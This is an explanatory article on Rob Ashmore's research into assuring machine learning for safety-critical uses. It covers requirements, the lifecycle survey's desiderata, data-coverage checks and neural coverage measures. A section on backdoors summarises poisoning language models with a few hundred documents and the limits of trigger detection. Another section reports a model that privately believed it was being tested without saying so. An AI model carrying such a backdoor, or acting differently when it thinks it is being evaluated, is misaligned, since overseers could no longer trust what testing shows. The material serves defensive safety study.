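# Rob Ashmore on assuring machine learning systems across their lifecycle

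## Who Rob Ashmore is, and why ordinary software assurance does not fit machine learning

Rob Ashmore is a safety researcher at the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), the research agency of the UK Ministry of Defence. Much of his published work concerns the evidence needed to justify using machine learning where an error can injure or kill someone. In machine learning, developers fit a model to examples instead of writing out the rules it should follow. Engineers have an established method for building confidence in safety-critical software, such as the programs that control an aircraft in flight. Ashmore argues that this method depends on a chain of written requirements, which a learned model breaks.

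In February 2019 he was a Dstl Fellow and a Programme Fellow of the Assuring Autonomy International Programme at the University of York. He was a Visiting Fellow of the same programme while working on his best-known publication, the survey *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle* (Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson, 2019), which appeared in a journal in 2021. The latest dated record of his post is from September 2023, when Ashmore, Hadley and Sharp (2023) gave Dstl as their address in *Reducing the Risk of a Software Common Mode Failure*. That paper is about redundant computers that fail together because they run the same software, and does not cover machine learning. The Safety-Critical Systems Club, a UK body that has published many of his papers, lists nothing newer by him in a catalogue running to May 2026. Searches found no record of a later post, and no public statement by him from 2023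 to 2026 on general-purpose AI or wider AI risk.

His Dstl papers usually carry a disclaimer: the ministry sponsored the research, but readers should not take the contents as its views or policy.

### Assurance and the safety case

Assurance is justified confidence, backed by evidence, that a system has a stated property, such as being safe enough for its use. It falls short of a guarantee, as Dstl stresses in *Assurance of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems* (2021), an introductory guide with no named author. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. "Assurance case" is the wider term and can cover any property.

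The Dstl guide advises developers to try to make the system misbehave, and says that if they find no negative evidence at all, they probably haven't looked hard enough. They also need more assurance as the risk grows, so a type of airliner that flies in large numbers for years needs far more than a handful of devices used briefly. Ashmore and colleagues use the same reasoning to explain why machine learning needs a higher standard of evidence than it has usually had. The owner of a smart camera can delete a blurred photograph, but a patient or passenger may have no remedy when a diagnostic tool or self-driving car gets something wrong.

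### How engineers assure software that people write

The traditional method starts from high-level requirements, which state what the software must do. Engineers break these down into low-level requirements, which state how the software must do it, often in pseudo-code or formulae, until a programmer can turn each one into code without guessing. Every low-level requirement traces back to a high-level one. DO-178C, a central standard for aircraft software, has this structure.

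Ashmore gives an example of this work in *The importance of intent*, a 2019 University of York blog post. Thrust reversers slow an aircraft after landing by turning an engine's thrust forwards, and they should be available only when the aircraft is on the ground. An engineer can't code "on the ground" directly, but might fit a weight-on-wheels switch to each main undercarriage strut and have the software report "on ground" when both switches give a signal.

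But a switch can break, and the requirement still has to hold. So the engineer adds an alternative: one switch is enough if the wheel on that strut is turning above a threshold speed. In a crosswind, though, the aircraft may land banked, with its weight on a single strut. On a wet runway, a wheel may aquaplane, sliding over the water without turning. Ashmore leaves the list open there, but these two conditions can occur together. An aircraft that lands banked on a wet runway may have only one switch pressed and a wheel on that strut that isn't turning. Neither rule is then satisfied, so the software treats the aircraft as airborne when the pilot needs the reversers.

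Engineers write requirements and then test the program against them. Ashmore and Sharp (2022), in *Generic Assurance Topics for Any Type of Programmable Content*, describe three failures that this process has to prevent. First, the developer may misunderstand what the user wanted. Clear, complete and consistent requirements help, as does deriving the program and its tests from them independently, because an ambiguity is then more likely to show up as a disagreement between the two. Second, the program may lack some behaviour that the requirements call for. Testing each requirement, known as requirements-based testing, should reveal the gap. Third, the program may do something nobody asked for. Tests derived from requirements aren't designed to find this, so engineers also measure structural coverage, which is how much of the code the tests have exercised.

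Suppose that every test of the "on ground" function passes, but no test has run the branch that handles a single switch. Ashmore and Banks (2021), in *The Utility of Neural Network Test Coverage Measures*, give three possible explanations for this kind of result. The code may be right and the requirements incomplete, because nobody wrote down the broken-switch case. The requirements may be right and the code may contain surplus behaviour. Or both may be right, and the testers missed a case. Engineers can't tell from the coverage figure which explanation is correct, but they can tell where to look. Full coverage with every test passed gives confidence that the requirements describe both what the software does and what it does not do, but Ashmore and Banks point out that it does not guarantee error-free code.

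Ashmore and Sharp explain that this confidence rests on two assumptions: that different behaviours come mainly from the structure of the code and not from data, and that engineers can break large-scale behaviour down into the small units where they measure coverage. Formal methods are another option. Engineers write requirements in a mathematical language and prove that the program meets them, which researchers have done successfully for a compiler and the core of an operating system. But engineers still need requirements to start from, and writing them in formal notation makes them precise but not necessarily complete.

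### Where the argument breaks

Ashmore was working on the problem by February 2017, when he and Elizabeth Lennon presented "Progress Towards the Assurance of Non-Traditional Software" at the Safety-Critical Systems Club's annual symposium. Banks and Ashmore later cited that paper in *Requirements Assurance in Machine Learning* (2019) for the observation that, in a machine-learned system, decomposed requirements do not dictate the software's behaviour. Ashmore and Sharp also cited it later, when they said that widely used software safety principles are so closely tied to traceable decomposition that they suit new kinds of software poorly.

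The first of the argument's two premises is that people use machine learning where they can collect examples of the behaviour they want but cannot describe it precisely. Banks and Ashmore add that if developers can specify the exact behaviour, machine learning is arguably the wrong choice for a safety-related job. This seems right as a generalisation, but the argument is much weaker when, for example, an engineer trains a network to imitate a slow calculation whose correct answers are already known.

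The second premise is that the training data then encode the requirements. Ashmore and colleagues say this in almost those words, and Banks and Ashmore call training data an abstract form of the low-level requirements. But a written low-level requirement covers every input within its scope, including those nobody thought to try, whereas a data set gives the right answer only for the examples in it. Banks and Ashmore acknowledge that what the model does between those examples also depends on the learning algorithm and the shape of the network. The Dstl guide makes the more cautious claim that training data express requirements only partially. It also points to the loss function, the formula that scores errors during training. That formula expresses a requirement of its own whenever some mistakes are worse than others, such as reading a stop sign as a speed limit.

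If both premises hold, the bottom of the chain is missing. There is no low-level requirement for a programmer to code, and so no small unit whose test results add up to a claim about the whole. Structural coverage loses most of its meaning too, because a neural network typically runs the same code for every input and its behaviour lies in the numbers it has learned. (Researchers have proposed coverage measures designed for networks, with mixed results.)

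Banks and Ashmore assess machine learning against five established principles of software safety, known as the "4+1" principles. Developers should identify system-level safety requirements, preserve the intent of those requirements when breaking them down, show that the software satisfies them, find and mitigate any hazardous behaviour the software introduces, and reach a level of confidence that matches the risk. In 2019 they judged that machine learning developers could adequately identify the system-level requirements and set the level of confidence they needed. The other three principles were harder to meet, because nobody could write down the exact behaviour, fully verify it, or predict it well enough to list the hazards.

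### Treating the data as requirements

Ashmore leaves open the possibility of assurance. If the data take the place of requirements, developers can examine the data as they would examine requirements. In the "on ground" example from his University of York post, thinking about what a requirement is for produces a list of cases that matter: the broken switch, the crosswind and the wet runway. Developers of a learned model can then ask how the training data represent each case and how verification addresses it. Ashmore concedes that confident answers may be hard to get, because data on some system failures are difficult, and perhaps unethical, to collect.

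Banks and Ashmore turn the same idea into a checklist. They take seven properties that DO-178C expects of low-level requirements and derive from them nine areas where developers need confidence in their training data.

| The training data should | Property of low-level requirements behind it |
|---|---|
| relate to the intent of the high-level requirements | traceable; algorithmically correct |
| contain no bias | algorithmically correct |
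| be sufficient | compliant with high-level requirements |
| be correct in form and in meaning | accurate and consistent; algorithmically correct |
| address normal conditions and faults | compliant with high-level requirements |
| be self-consistent | accurate and consistent |
| conform to standards | conforming to standards |
| be compatible with the target computer | compatible with the target computer |
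| be verifiable | verifiable |

They illustrate the list with a fictional drone that must detect when it has landed on an unprepared strip, where wheel switches would not work. A neural network takes in acceleration, airspeed and the height measured by a laser altimeter, and classifies the drone as in the air, on approach, landing or landed. The developers record real landings by a light aircraft on various surfaces and use a generative tool to produce more.

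The recorded landings will cover fewer weather conditions than the drone may meet, and the generative tool can amplify any resulting bias. If the data has few examples of some conditions, the operator may have to keep the drone out of them until the developers collect more. It is also reasonable to assume that one of the network's four inputs may fail at any time, so the data should include landings where the altimeter shows 100 feet and the other inputs indicate a landing. Covering three failures at once would be unreasonable. Most of the failure examples have to be synthetic because developers are unlikely to fly many landings with deliberately broken sensors.

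Self-consistency can be hard to achieve. If a landing is very smooth and stray reflections in wet conditions give a false height, the readings can be almost the same as those in flight, even though they are labelled "landing". More data of the same kind won't separate the two, so the developers may have to redesign the system and add a sensor.

The checklist looks useful for finding problems early, but it is thin evidence of safety. The drone is hypothetical and Banks and Ashmore trained no network, so nobody can tell from the paper whether a data set that satisfied all nine areas would produce a safe model. They call the nine areas a bare minimum and say the list may be incomplete. The table also relies on the word "sufficient", but the paper gives no way to decide how much data is enough.

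### How much decomposition survives

Engineers can still decompose requirements to some extent for a system with a learned component. Ashmore and colleagues say that the requirements for a model that classifies British road signs can come from those for a self-driving car meant for UK roads. In the drone example, a one-line system requirement becomes a software requirement that lists the inputs and the four permitted outputs. Ashmore and Banks accept that some decomposition may be possible, but say it never reaches a level that a programmer could code against.

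The objection can go further, because Ashmore's list of cases is itself a kind of decomposition, by circumstance instead of by function. Crosswind landings can have their own requirement, training examples and tests, but not their own part of the network. If an engineer discovers the wet-runway problem in hand-written code, they can add a condition and a test for it, and trace which other behaviour the change affects. With a learned model, they add examples and retrain, and the earlier test results may no longer hold. When a test fails, it can be hard to know how to change the algorithm, which the Dstl guide lists among the significant differences from traditional software.

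Requirements for hand-written software can also be incomplete, so the contrast with machine learning is weaker than it first appears. The "on ground" requirement was incomplete several times over, and Ashmore and Banks admit that requirements-based testing may not detect incomplete requirements. Developers of either kind of software can overlook the crosswind. The argument is therefore strongest as a narrower claim that requirements can be decomposed down to the learned component but not within it, which is one level above where traditional assurance does its detailed checking.

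Hawkins and Shahbeigi (2025) still warn in *Specifying Safety Requirements for Machine Learning Components in Autonomous Systems* that traditional approaches to safety requirements may not apply well to machine learning. Shahbeigi, Hawkins and colleagues, a York group that includes Ashmore's co-author Colin Paterson, say that systematically specifying traceable requirements is one of the most significant challenges in using machine learning in safety-critical systems.

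Better requirements might not be enough. In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) say that classical assurance requires near-complete understanding of how critical components behave, which they report is considered infeasible for machine learning. In a 2025 revision, they add that testing alone is insufficient for assurance. If they are right, developers may have to rely on containment, for example a conventional monitor that can override the learned component. Banks and Ashmore had considered this in 2019 and saw that a monitor strict enough to restore the old guarantees could also cancel the benefits of using machine learning.

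## The four stages of the lifecycle and what each must show

In *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle*, a survey published in the refereed journal ACM Computing Surveys, Ashmore and colleagues argue that a safety case for a learned model needs evidence from every stage of the model's life, from the first training examples to updates in service. The earlier surveys they found covered only a single stage or a narrow aspect of assurance. By their account, none of the successful uses of machine learning at the time was safety-critical.

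The lifecycle has four stages. In data management, developers collect examples, label them and add synthetic ones where real ones are scarce. They also set aside verification data for an independent team. In model learning, they choose a type of model and fit it to the training data. In model verification, the independent team tests the finished model and may try to prove mathematically that it has certain properties. In model deployment, engineers build the model into a larger system, monitor it and update it.

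Developers often return to an earlier stage after seeing the results of a later one. If a model performs badly in training, they describe its shortfalls in a performance deficit report and go back for more or better data. If it fails verification, they return to data management or model learning, depending on what went wrong. For example, if tests show that a vehicle detector misses white cars driving away from the camera on forest roads, they can collect or generate images of such scenes and retrain it. They can also use inputs recorded in service to develop the next version. Returning to model learning is harder, because Ashmore and colleagues found no general method for working out from a failed test which model type or training settings to change.

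### Fourteen desiderata

For each stage, the survey defines desiderata, the properties the stage's product should have to support a safety case. The last column gives the number of open research problems the survey lists under each one.

| Stage | Desideratum | Meaning | Example | Open problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Relevant | The data match the intended use | German road signs do not suit a car for UK roads | 3 |
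| Data | Complete | The samples cover the conditions of use, in suitable combinations | Animals of one type should not all appear against the same background | 3 |
| Data | Balanced | No class or feature dominates the data set | A set made up almost entirely of people aged 20 to 40 fails | 3 |
| Data | Accurate | Measurements and labels are right | Labellers need a rule for a person walking astride a bicycle | 2 |
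| Model | Performant | The model scores well on measures that matter in use | A diagnostic model finds most real cases of a disease | 4 |
| Model | Robust | It still works when inputs differ from the training data | The road floods, or a sensor fails | 2 |
| Model | Reusable | Developers can use it, or parts of it, elsewhere | Part of a face-recognition network helps to detect tired operators | 2 |
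| Model | Interpretable | People can analyse why it gave an output | A decision tree shows why a system handed control to a human | 2 |
| Verification | Comprehensive | The checks cover all requirements, operating conditions and earlier desiderata | The team checks the training data as well as the model's accuracy | 3 |
| Verification | Contextually relevant | The checks correspond to things that matter in the real system | Tests for a car vary the weather, not just image contrast | 3 |
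| Verification | Comprehensible | The people who rely on the results can understand them | A report identifies the kind of car that the model misses | 2 |
| Deployment | Fit-for-purpose | The model suits this particular system | A model that is adequate in one vehicle may be inadequate in another | 2 |
| Deployment | Tolerated | The system copes with occasional wrong outputs | Conventional software takes over after an invalid output | 3 |
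| Deployment | Adaptable | Engineers can change the model safely | A car accepts updates only when parked and empty | 1 |

A data set can be balanced without being complete, because balance depends only on the data set itself, while completeness depends on how the data compare with the world. A set with a thousand photographs of every road sign is balanced, but it is incomplete if the photographers worked only in daylight.

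The case for including "reusable" is that developers reuse models to save training time, though a model that nobody can reuse may be perfectly safe. Evidence about the old model may carry over to the new one if the assumptions behind it still hold, but the old model's faults may carry over too.

### Four kinds of input

Developers can't judge whether data are complete without saying what the data should cover. Ashmore and colleagues define four sets of inputs for this purpose.

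The input domain contains everything the software can accept. For a greyscale image of 256 by 256 pixels with 256 shades, that is $256^{65536}$ possible images, a number with more than 157,000 digits, and nearly all of them look like static. The operational domain is the much smaller set of inputs that the model may be expected to receive in its intended use. The failure domain contains inputs that result from a fault elsewhere in the system, and the adversarial domain contains those an attacker might supply.

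A fly on the camera lens belongs to the operational domain because flies are part of the environment, while a cracked lens belongs to the failure domain because the system itself has changed. The two images might look similar, but developers learn about flies by studying where the car will drive, and about cracks by checking the system's design for what can break. The design may also make some training examples unnecessary. For example, if the camera's self-test detects the crack and the system then withholds the images, the model never receives them.

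The survey lists completeness as an open problem for the operational, failure and adversarial domains. It is difficult in the failure domain because developers need synthetic examples but have no verified way to produce them.

### A road-sign classifier from start to finish

The survey mentions a classifier of British road signs only briefly, but the classifier is simple enough to follow through all four stages. Suppose a company needs one for a self-driving car.

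The company could download an existing set of German signs, but that data would not be relevant, so it photographs British signs. Photographs taken in summer will include few snow-covered signs, and some signs are rare in any season. The company may fill these gaps with simulated images, but it then has to show that they reflect real roads rather than quirks of the simulator. The independent team's verification data can include signs chosen because they are hard to recognise, such as one half hidden by a branch.

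In model learning, the company must decide what counts as good performance. If the classifier gets 99% of 10,000 validation images right, it still makes 100 errors, which could include every stop sign if the set contains only 100 of them. The survey therefore recommends measures for each class, or weighted measures, when classes are unequal in size. To make the model more robust, the developers can erase random patches of the training images so that it does not depend on any one part of a sign.

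The verification team can then add artificial fog to its photographs. A 30 mph sign is still a 30 mph sign in fog, so the team doesn't need to relabel them. A formal method can prove that the classifier gives the same answer for every image within a small distance of a given photograph. But "distance" usually means a change in pixel values, and Ashmore and colleagues warn that such a proof reveals little about which real disturbances the system can withstand. If the classifier fails in fog, the company goes back to collect foggy images.

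In deployment, the car's computer may handle numbers with less precision than the machines used for training, so engineers need to repeat tests on the car's hardware. The car should record the classifier's inputs for accident investigators. If the company starts selling the car in France, it widens the operational domain beyond what its earlier evidence covers. When the company updates the model, it can require the car to be stationary, locked and empty. A system that can't stop for an update could run two copies of the model and replace one while the other works.

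### Tolerating wrong outputs

The classifier will still sometimes misread a sign. Ashmore and colleagues consider it unreasonable to expect a learned model to be as reliable as traditional hardware or software, so the wider system has to detect a wrong output and replace it with something suitable. They describe three designs for doing this.

A monitor is a simple check on the model's output. It might reject a 20 mph reading on a motorway. The system then runs the model again, using a new camera frame if the model always gives the same answer to the same input. Such a monitor catches only implausible outputs, so a 40 mph sign misread as 50 could pass. Making the check stricter trades off against usefulness, as Banks and Ashmore saw, and the survey lists this as an open problem.

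A switch replaces a rejected output with the output of a conventional program, a fixed safe value or the model's last good output. All three have drawbacks for road signs. Conventional software may be bad at reading signs, which is why the company wanted machine learning. Assuming the lowest speed limit could make the car brake hard in fast traffic, and keeping the previous limit is wrong whenever the limit has just changed. A human driver can also act as the fallback or the monitor.

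An aggregator combines the outputs of several models, for example by majority vote. The idea comes from n-version programming, in which separate teams write the same program in the hope that they will make different mistakes. Suppose three classifiers each misread 1% of signs. If their errors are independent, two or more will misread the same sign about 0.03% of the time. But if half of each classifier's errors are on signs that all three misread, the vote is wrong on at least 0.5% of signs, about 17 times as often.

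Shared errors are likely when the models learn from the same data. If the photographs include no snow-covered signs, all three models have the same gap, even if their internal structures differ. Collecting three separate sets of photographs might not help much if the company sends the same cars down the same roads. Another open problem in 2019 was how much independence developers can achieve with shared training data, so a vote among such models is weak evidence of safety unless someone has measured how often they fail together.

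### The 35 open challenges

The survey lists 35 open challenges: 11 for data management, 10 for model learning, 8 for verification and 6 for deployment. All but one of the data challenges lie outside the core process of learning a model, and Ashmore and colleagues conclude that researchers had paid these areas too little attention. They suggest that widespread use of ready-made data sets had made problems with collecting and labelling data less visible. Half of the learning challenges concern how to connect a model's measured behaviour with the setting where people will use it.

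The counts are a poor guide to difficulty because they depend on how finely the survey divides each problem. Deployment has the lowest count partly because few manufacturers, if any, had large numbers of autonomous systems in service at the time. That may also be why only two of the survey's methods help with updating a model.

Recent work bears directly on three of the challenges.

#### Detecting backdoors in data (DM01)

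A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that an attacker plants in a model, often by tampering with its training data. It appears only in response to a trigger. For example, a particular sticker on a stop sign might make the road-sign classifier read it as a speed limit. The survey recommended getting data from trustworthy sources and protecting the data in transit.

Adding clean data is a poor defence against poisoning. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained language models of four sizes on data containing poisoned documents. A hundred poisoned documents were not enough, but with 250, every model learned to produce gibberish after the trigger. The largest model did so even though it had trained on over 20 times more clean data than the smallest, and the poison made up 0.00016% of its training text.

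Most recent detection work examines the finished model rather than the data. In 2026 the US intelligence research agency IARPA published the final report of its programme on the problem, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, by Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues. They found that detection is feasible, but that statistical checks of a model's internal numbers work best on small models and degrade badly on large ones, so these checks suit a road-sign classifier better than a chatbot. They could not reliably remove a backdoor after finding it. They also found that models can acquire similar weaknesses with no attacker involved, for example by associating cows with grass. In the survey's terms, that would be a problem of incomplete data.

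In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 language models with backdoors and tested what a defender could find without the training data or a clean model for comparison. No method reliably exposed every backdoor. The best one ranked about 24,000 candidate words by how often each set off the bad behaviour. It put the real trigger first in 14 of 28 cases, but the researchers had added that trigger to the list. Methods that searched without a list never found it.

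Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, describe a method that doesn't require knowing the trigger or the behaviour. They train a clean public model to reproduce the suspect model's internal activity on ordinary prompts, then look for prompts where the two still differ. The largest differences cluster around the trigger and related subjects. This is progress, but the defender needs a model known to be clean and test prompts that come close to the trigger. DM01 remains open, especially if it is read literally as finding the poison in a data set.

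#### Explaining a complex model as a whole (ML09)

The survey distinguishes local explanations, which cover one decision, from global ones, which cover everything a model might do. In 2019 no global method gave people useful insight into a complex model.

That is still the case, and two leading research teams have moved away from the most ambitious version of the goal. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's team long aimed to fully understand the mechanisms of neural networks. It now concentrates more on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 18 months, such as investigating unwanted behaviour. Google DeepMind's team described a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025).

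Local explanations have improved. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train one language model to describe another's internal activity in words and a second to reconstruct the activity from the description. In a check before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases where the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. The training rewards accurate reconstruction, which does not guarantee a faithful explanation, so the researchers checked their findings with other methods. A collection of these descriptions also does not let an assessor predict what the model will do on other inputs. The survey lists moving from local cases to global properties as a separate open problem (ML10).

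#### Measuring confidence in an output (MD03)

A switch would be much easier to design if the model's output indicated when it was likely to be wrong. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 language models on 200 multiple-choice questions and prompted them for the probability that each answer was right. Each answer's score is the squared difference between that probability and the result, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. An answer given with 90% confidence therefore scores 0.01 if it is right and 0.81 if it is wrong. The average over all the questions is the Brier score, and lower is better. A model that guessed among four options and always stated 25% would score 0.1875. Five of the 15 models did worse, while the two best, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, scored 0.103.

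The Brier score also rewards correct answers, so it is not a pure measure of honest confidence. Claude Opus 4.6 tied for first even though it was underconfident on all four types of question. More worryingly, Moore (2026) found in a preregistered study, *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, that language models were overconfident on average, and most overconfident on the hardest tests. A switch that relied on stated confidence would therefore get the least warning on the hardest tests, where warning matters most.

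An image classifier expresses its confidence in numerical scores rather than words, but the problem is similar. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, reports that neural networks' confidence is still significantly inaccurate, usually because it is too high. Researchers can now measure the problem well, but safety engineers still can't rely on a confidence figure without other protection.

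### How far the framework reaches

The survey catalogues methods and marks which desiderata each one fully or partly supports. It gives no way to work out how many foggy photographs the road-sign company needs. Ashmore and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem with test coverage, for which they say nobody can yet set a threshold. The best defence of this omission is that the right amount depends on the risk, so the figure belongs in the safety case for a particular system. York's AMLAS method gives developers a process for building that case, but they still have to turn test results into a judgement about accidents, and the survey offers no way to do this.

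The framework also leaves out the assurance of the whole system, which Ashmore and colleagues call too vast a subject for a single paper. That limit is reasonable because safety engineers have other methods for whole systems, but assuring the machine learning component still requires knowledge of the system around it. Developers need to know what can break elsewhere in a car to define the failure domain, and what the car does after misreading a sign to judge whether it can tolerate the error. The framework works best if system engineers take part from the data stage onwards.

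The framework's most serious limit today is that it assumes a bounded operational domain, such as that of a road-sign classifier. A general-purpose language model accepts almost any text, and its users decide what it is for, so "complete" has no clear meaning. Reese and colleagues describe a related difficulty with backdoor detection, where traditional methods are infeasible for large language models because there are so many possible text inputs.

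A developer can respond by restricting how the model is used instead of restricting the model itself. A hospital might allow a language model only to sort referral letters into six categories. It could then define the letters it expects, test the model on them and reject any output other than those categories. The survey supports this approach, because it applies "fit-for-purpose" to a model within a specific system. The approach works well for verification and deployment but much less well for data management, since the hospital usually can't inspect the training data of a model it has bought, and a backdoor in those data could still affect how the model sorts the letters.

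## Measuring what the training data and the tests cover

Developers need a way to find gaps in their training data, and verification teams need a way to tell when they have tested enough. Ashmore published work on both problems in 2018, a year before the lifecycle survey. He and Matthew Hill, also of Dstl, wrote *Boxing Clever*, which describes simple geometric checks on a training set. He, Hill and four others also adapted a coverage measure from aircraft software to neural networks. The data checks are useful within narrow limits, but the coverage measures have fared worse.

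### Counting samples in boxes

Ashmore and Hill treat each training sample as a point in space, with one dimension for each feature. They rescale every feature so that its smallest value in the training set becomes 0 and its largest becomes 1. One of their data sets, Iris, has four petal and sepal measurements for each of 150 flowers. The sepals are between 4.3 and 7.9 cm long, so a length of 6.1 cm becomes 0.5. After rescaling, the points for all 150 flowers lie in a four-dimensional cube with sides of length 1.

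To estimate how densely the data cover the area around a sample, they centre a box on it and count the samples inside. If part of the box sticks out of the cube, they slide it back in. The size of the box comes from a simple calculation. If $n$ samples lay evenly across $d$ features, a box with sides of length $l$ would hold a fraction $l^d$ of them. A box that should hold $x$ samples therefore has sides of length

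$$l = (x/n)^{1/d}$$

For Iris, with $x = 10$, this gives $(10/150)^{1/4}$, or about 0.51. The box spans about half the range of every measurement but takes up only a fifteenth of the cube's volume.

Real samples cluster, so some boxes hold far more than 10 and others far fewer. Ashmore and Hill divide the 99th percentile of these counts by the 1st. In their experience, a ratio under 100 may be reasonable, while one over 1,000 may need special justification. These are rules of thumb with no established link to a model's error rate. Uneven sampling can also be deliberate, for example when developers collect extra photographs of road signs that look alike.

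A sample that is the only one in its box is worth checking, because it may be a recording error or have an unusually large effect on the trained model. Ashmore and Hill also used a set of handwritten digits, each stored as eight successive pen positions. The sample from the sparsest region of this set could be an oddly drawn 6 or perhaps an 8, while the one from the densest region is an ordinary 2.

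The method breaks down when there are many features. With a million samples and 100 features, a box that should hold 10 samples has sides of about 0.89. Two samples in the same box can differ by most of the range on every feature, so the count is a poor measure of coverage in any particular neighbourhood. More data would hardly help, because developers would need $10^{101}$ samples to shrink the sides to 0.1.

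### Finding the gaps

Ashmore and Hill also look for regions with no samples, using a search method by Lemley and colleagues. The search starts from a random point and extends a box along each dimension until it reaches the value of any sample in that dimension. It then expands the box in all directions at once, stopping each side when it meets a sample, which leaves an empty hyper-rectangle. Repeating the search from other points and keeping the largest box should reveal the big gaps, since a random point is more likely to land in a big gap than a small one. The search may still miss the largest gap.

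The largest empty region they found in Iris covers the full range of both sepal measurements, petal lengths above 0.15 and petal widths below 0.38. Its volume is 0.85 × 0.38, or about 32% of the cube. In the original units, no flower in the set has petals both longer than about 1.9 cm and narrower than about 1 cm. Deciding whether a gap like this makes the data incomplete takes knowledge of the operational domain. Here, a botanist would have to judge whether such flowers grow. If they do, the developers need to collect more data; otherwise the gap is harmless.

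The size of an empty region can also be misleading. Ashmore and Hill searched the handwritten digits and found that the entire interior of the cube was empty, because every digit touches the edges of its frame and so every sample lies on the surface of the cube. They got a more useful result by searching only the four features that record where the pen starts and finishes.

A variation finds regions that contain only one class. To find one for the digit 5, it removes all the 5s from the data, starts from the position of one of them and looks for an empty box among the remaining digits. Any training sample in that box must be a 5. The method then shrinks the box to fit the samples inside. One box holds over 34% of the 5s, and another holds over 57% of the 6s, yet each takes up less than 0.5% of the cube. A team that chose test inputs at random from the cube could therefore easily miss the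 regions where much of its data lies.

The team can generate new inputs inside the "5" box and see how the model classifies them. If it classifies many of them as something other than 5, that would be a reason for concern but wouldn't prove the model wrong, because the box shows only that no other digit appeared there in the training data.

### Monitoring distribution shift

The same boxes can help engineers detect distribution shift, a difference between the inputs met in use and those represented in the training data. The lifecycle survey lists this as an open challenge (MD01). Ashmore and Hill first check single inputs. An input outside the cube has at least one value beyond the range of the training data, and one inside an empty hyper-rectangle has a combination of values that the training data lack. They advise some leeway for inputs just over a boundary.

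A shift can also occur when ordinary inputs start to arrive in different proportions, even if no single input is unusual. To detect this, Ashmore and Hill start in a densely sampled part of the cube and draw nested boxes that hold about 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of the training data. These divide the cube into five zones: the innermost box, three layers around it and everything outside the largest box. A chi-squared test then compares the number of training samples in each zone with the number of inputs that fall there during use.

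Here is an invented example. The training set has 1,000 samples, and engineers have recorded 100 inputs in use.

| Zone, from the centre outwards | Training samples | Inputs in use | Inputs expected without a shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 10 | 19.1 |
| 2 | 200 | 15 | 19.5 |
| 3 | 200 | 20 | 20.0 |
| 4 | 200 | 25 | 20.5 |
| 5 | 200 | 30 | 20.9 |

To get the expected counts, the engineers pool both sets and assign 100/1,100 of each zone's total to the inputs in use. For each count in both sets, they square the difference between the observed and expected counts and divide by the expected count. These results add up to about 11.4. With five zones and two sets, the test has 4 degrees of freedom, so the p-value is about 0.02. If nothing had shifted, a difference at least this large would occur in about one test in 50, so engineers who ran the test weekly and raised an alarm at that level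 would get about one false alarm a year.

Ashmore and Hill accept that their method discards much useful information. For example, the five counts would stay the same if inputs moved from one side of a layer to the other. They suggest using the method on limited hardware or to trigger a slower, more detailed check. They also acknowledge that their trials were extremely simple. Random selections from the training data did not routinely raise an alarm, while inputs with scrambled or random feature values did.

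They also note that the whole approach assumes the features are unconnected, which is untrue of the pixels in an image, and that it may be less informative with very many features. They suggest first converting each image into a much shorter list of numbers that preserves its important characteristics.

Current tools such as DataEval, a toolkit for checking machine learning data, can work in a similar way. Its tutorial *Monitor shifts in operational data* covers detecting shift in embeddings, the lists of numbers with which a network summarises its inputs. Users can choose between several detectors with different strengths, check successive segments of data and compare the mix of labels in training and in use. *Distribution Shift*, another part of the manual, treats shift as "a planning assumption" for systems with long service lives.

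Engineers in 2026 can therefore run these checks with ready-made software, but interpreting an alarm is harder. A detector can show that a car's camera images have changed since summer, but not whether the road-sign classifier now makes more mistakes. To find that out, someone has to label a sample of the new images. A detector that relies on embeddings could also miss a change to foggy weather if the network that produces them was insensitive to fog.

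### Adapting an aviation measure to neural networks

A neural network consists of layers of units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies the previous layer's outputs by learned weights and adds them up. In the most common design, it outputs the total if it is positive and zero otherwise. In 2017, a project called DeepXplore introduced neuron coverage, which is the share of neurons that at least one test activates. Some versions count a neuron as activated only if its output exceeds a chosen threshold.

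This measure is easy to satisfy because a few inputs from the training data can activate every neuron, as *Testing Deep Neural Networks* (2018) points out. Youcheng Sun, Xiaowei Huang and Daniel Kroening wrote the paper with James Sharp, Hill and Ashmore of Dstl. They based a stricter set of measures on modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC). NASA developed MC/DC, and guidance for aircraft software applies it to the most critical programs.

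Under MC/DC, tests must show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. For example, a program might decide that an aircraft is on the ground when both wheel switches are pressed. Testing it with both switches pressed and then with neither would cover both states of each switch and both answers. But a faulty program that used only the left switch would pass those two tests. MC/DC also requires a test with only the left switch pressed, which would expose the fault, and one with only the right switch pressed.

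Sun and colleagues treat a neuron as a decision and the neurons in the previous layer as its conditions. They define four ways for two test inputs to cover a pair of neurons in adjacent layers.

| Criterion | Neuron in the earlier layer | Neuron in the later layer |
|---|---|---|
| Sign-sign | Its total changes sign, and no other in its layer does | Its total changes sign |
| Value-sign | Its value changes a lot, but no total in its layer changes sign | Its total changes sign |
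| Sign-value | Its total changes sign, and no other in its layer does | Its value changes a lot, but its total keeps its sign |
| Value-value | Its value changes a lot, but no total in its layer changes sign | Its value changes a lot, but its total keeps its sign |

Developers decide what counts as "a lot". Coverage is the percentage of neuron pairs that the tests cover. Full sign-sign coverage guarantees full neuron coverage.

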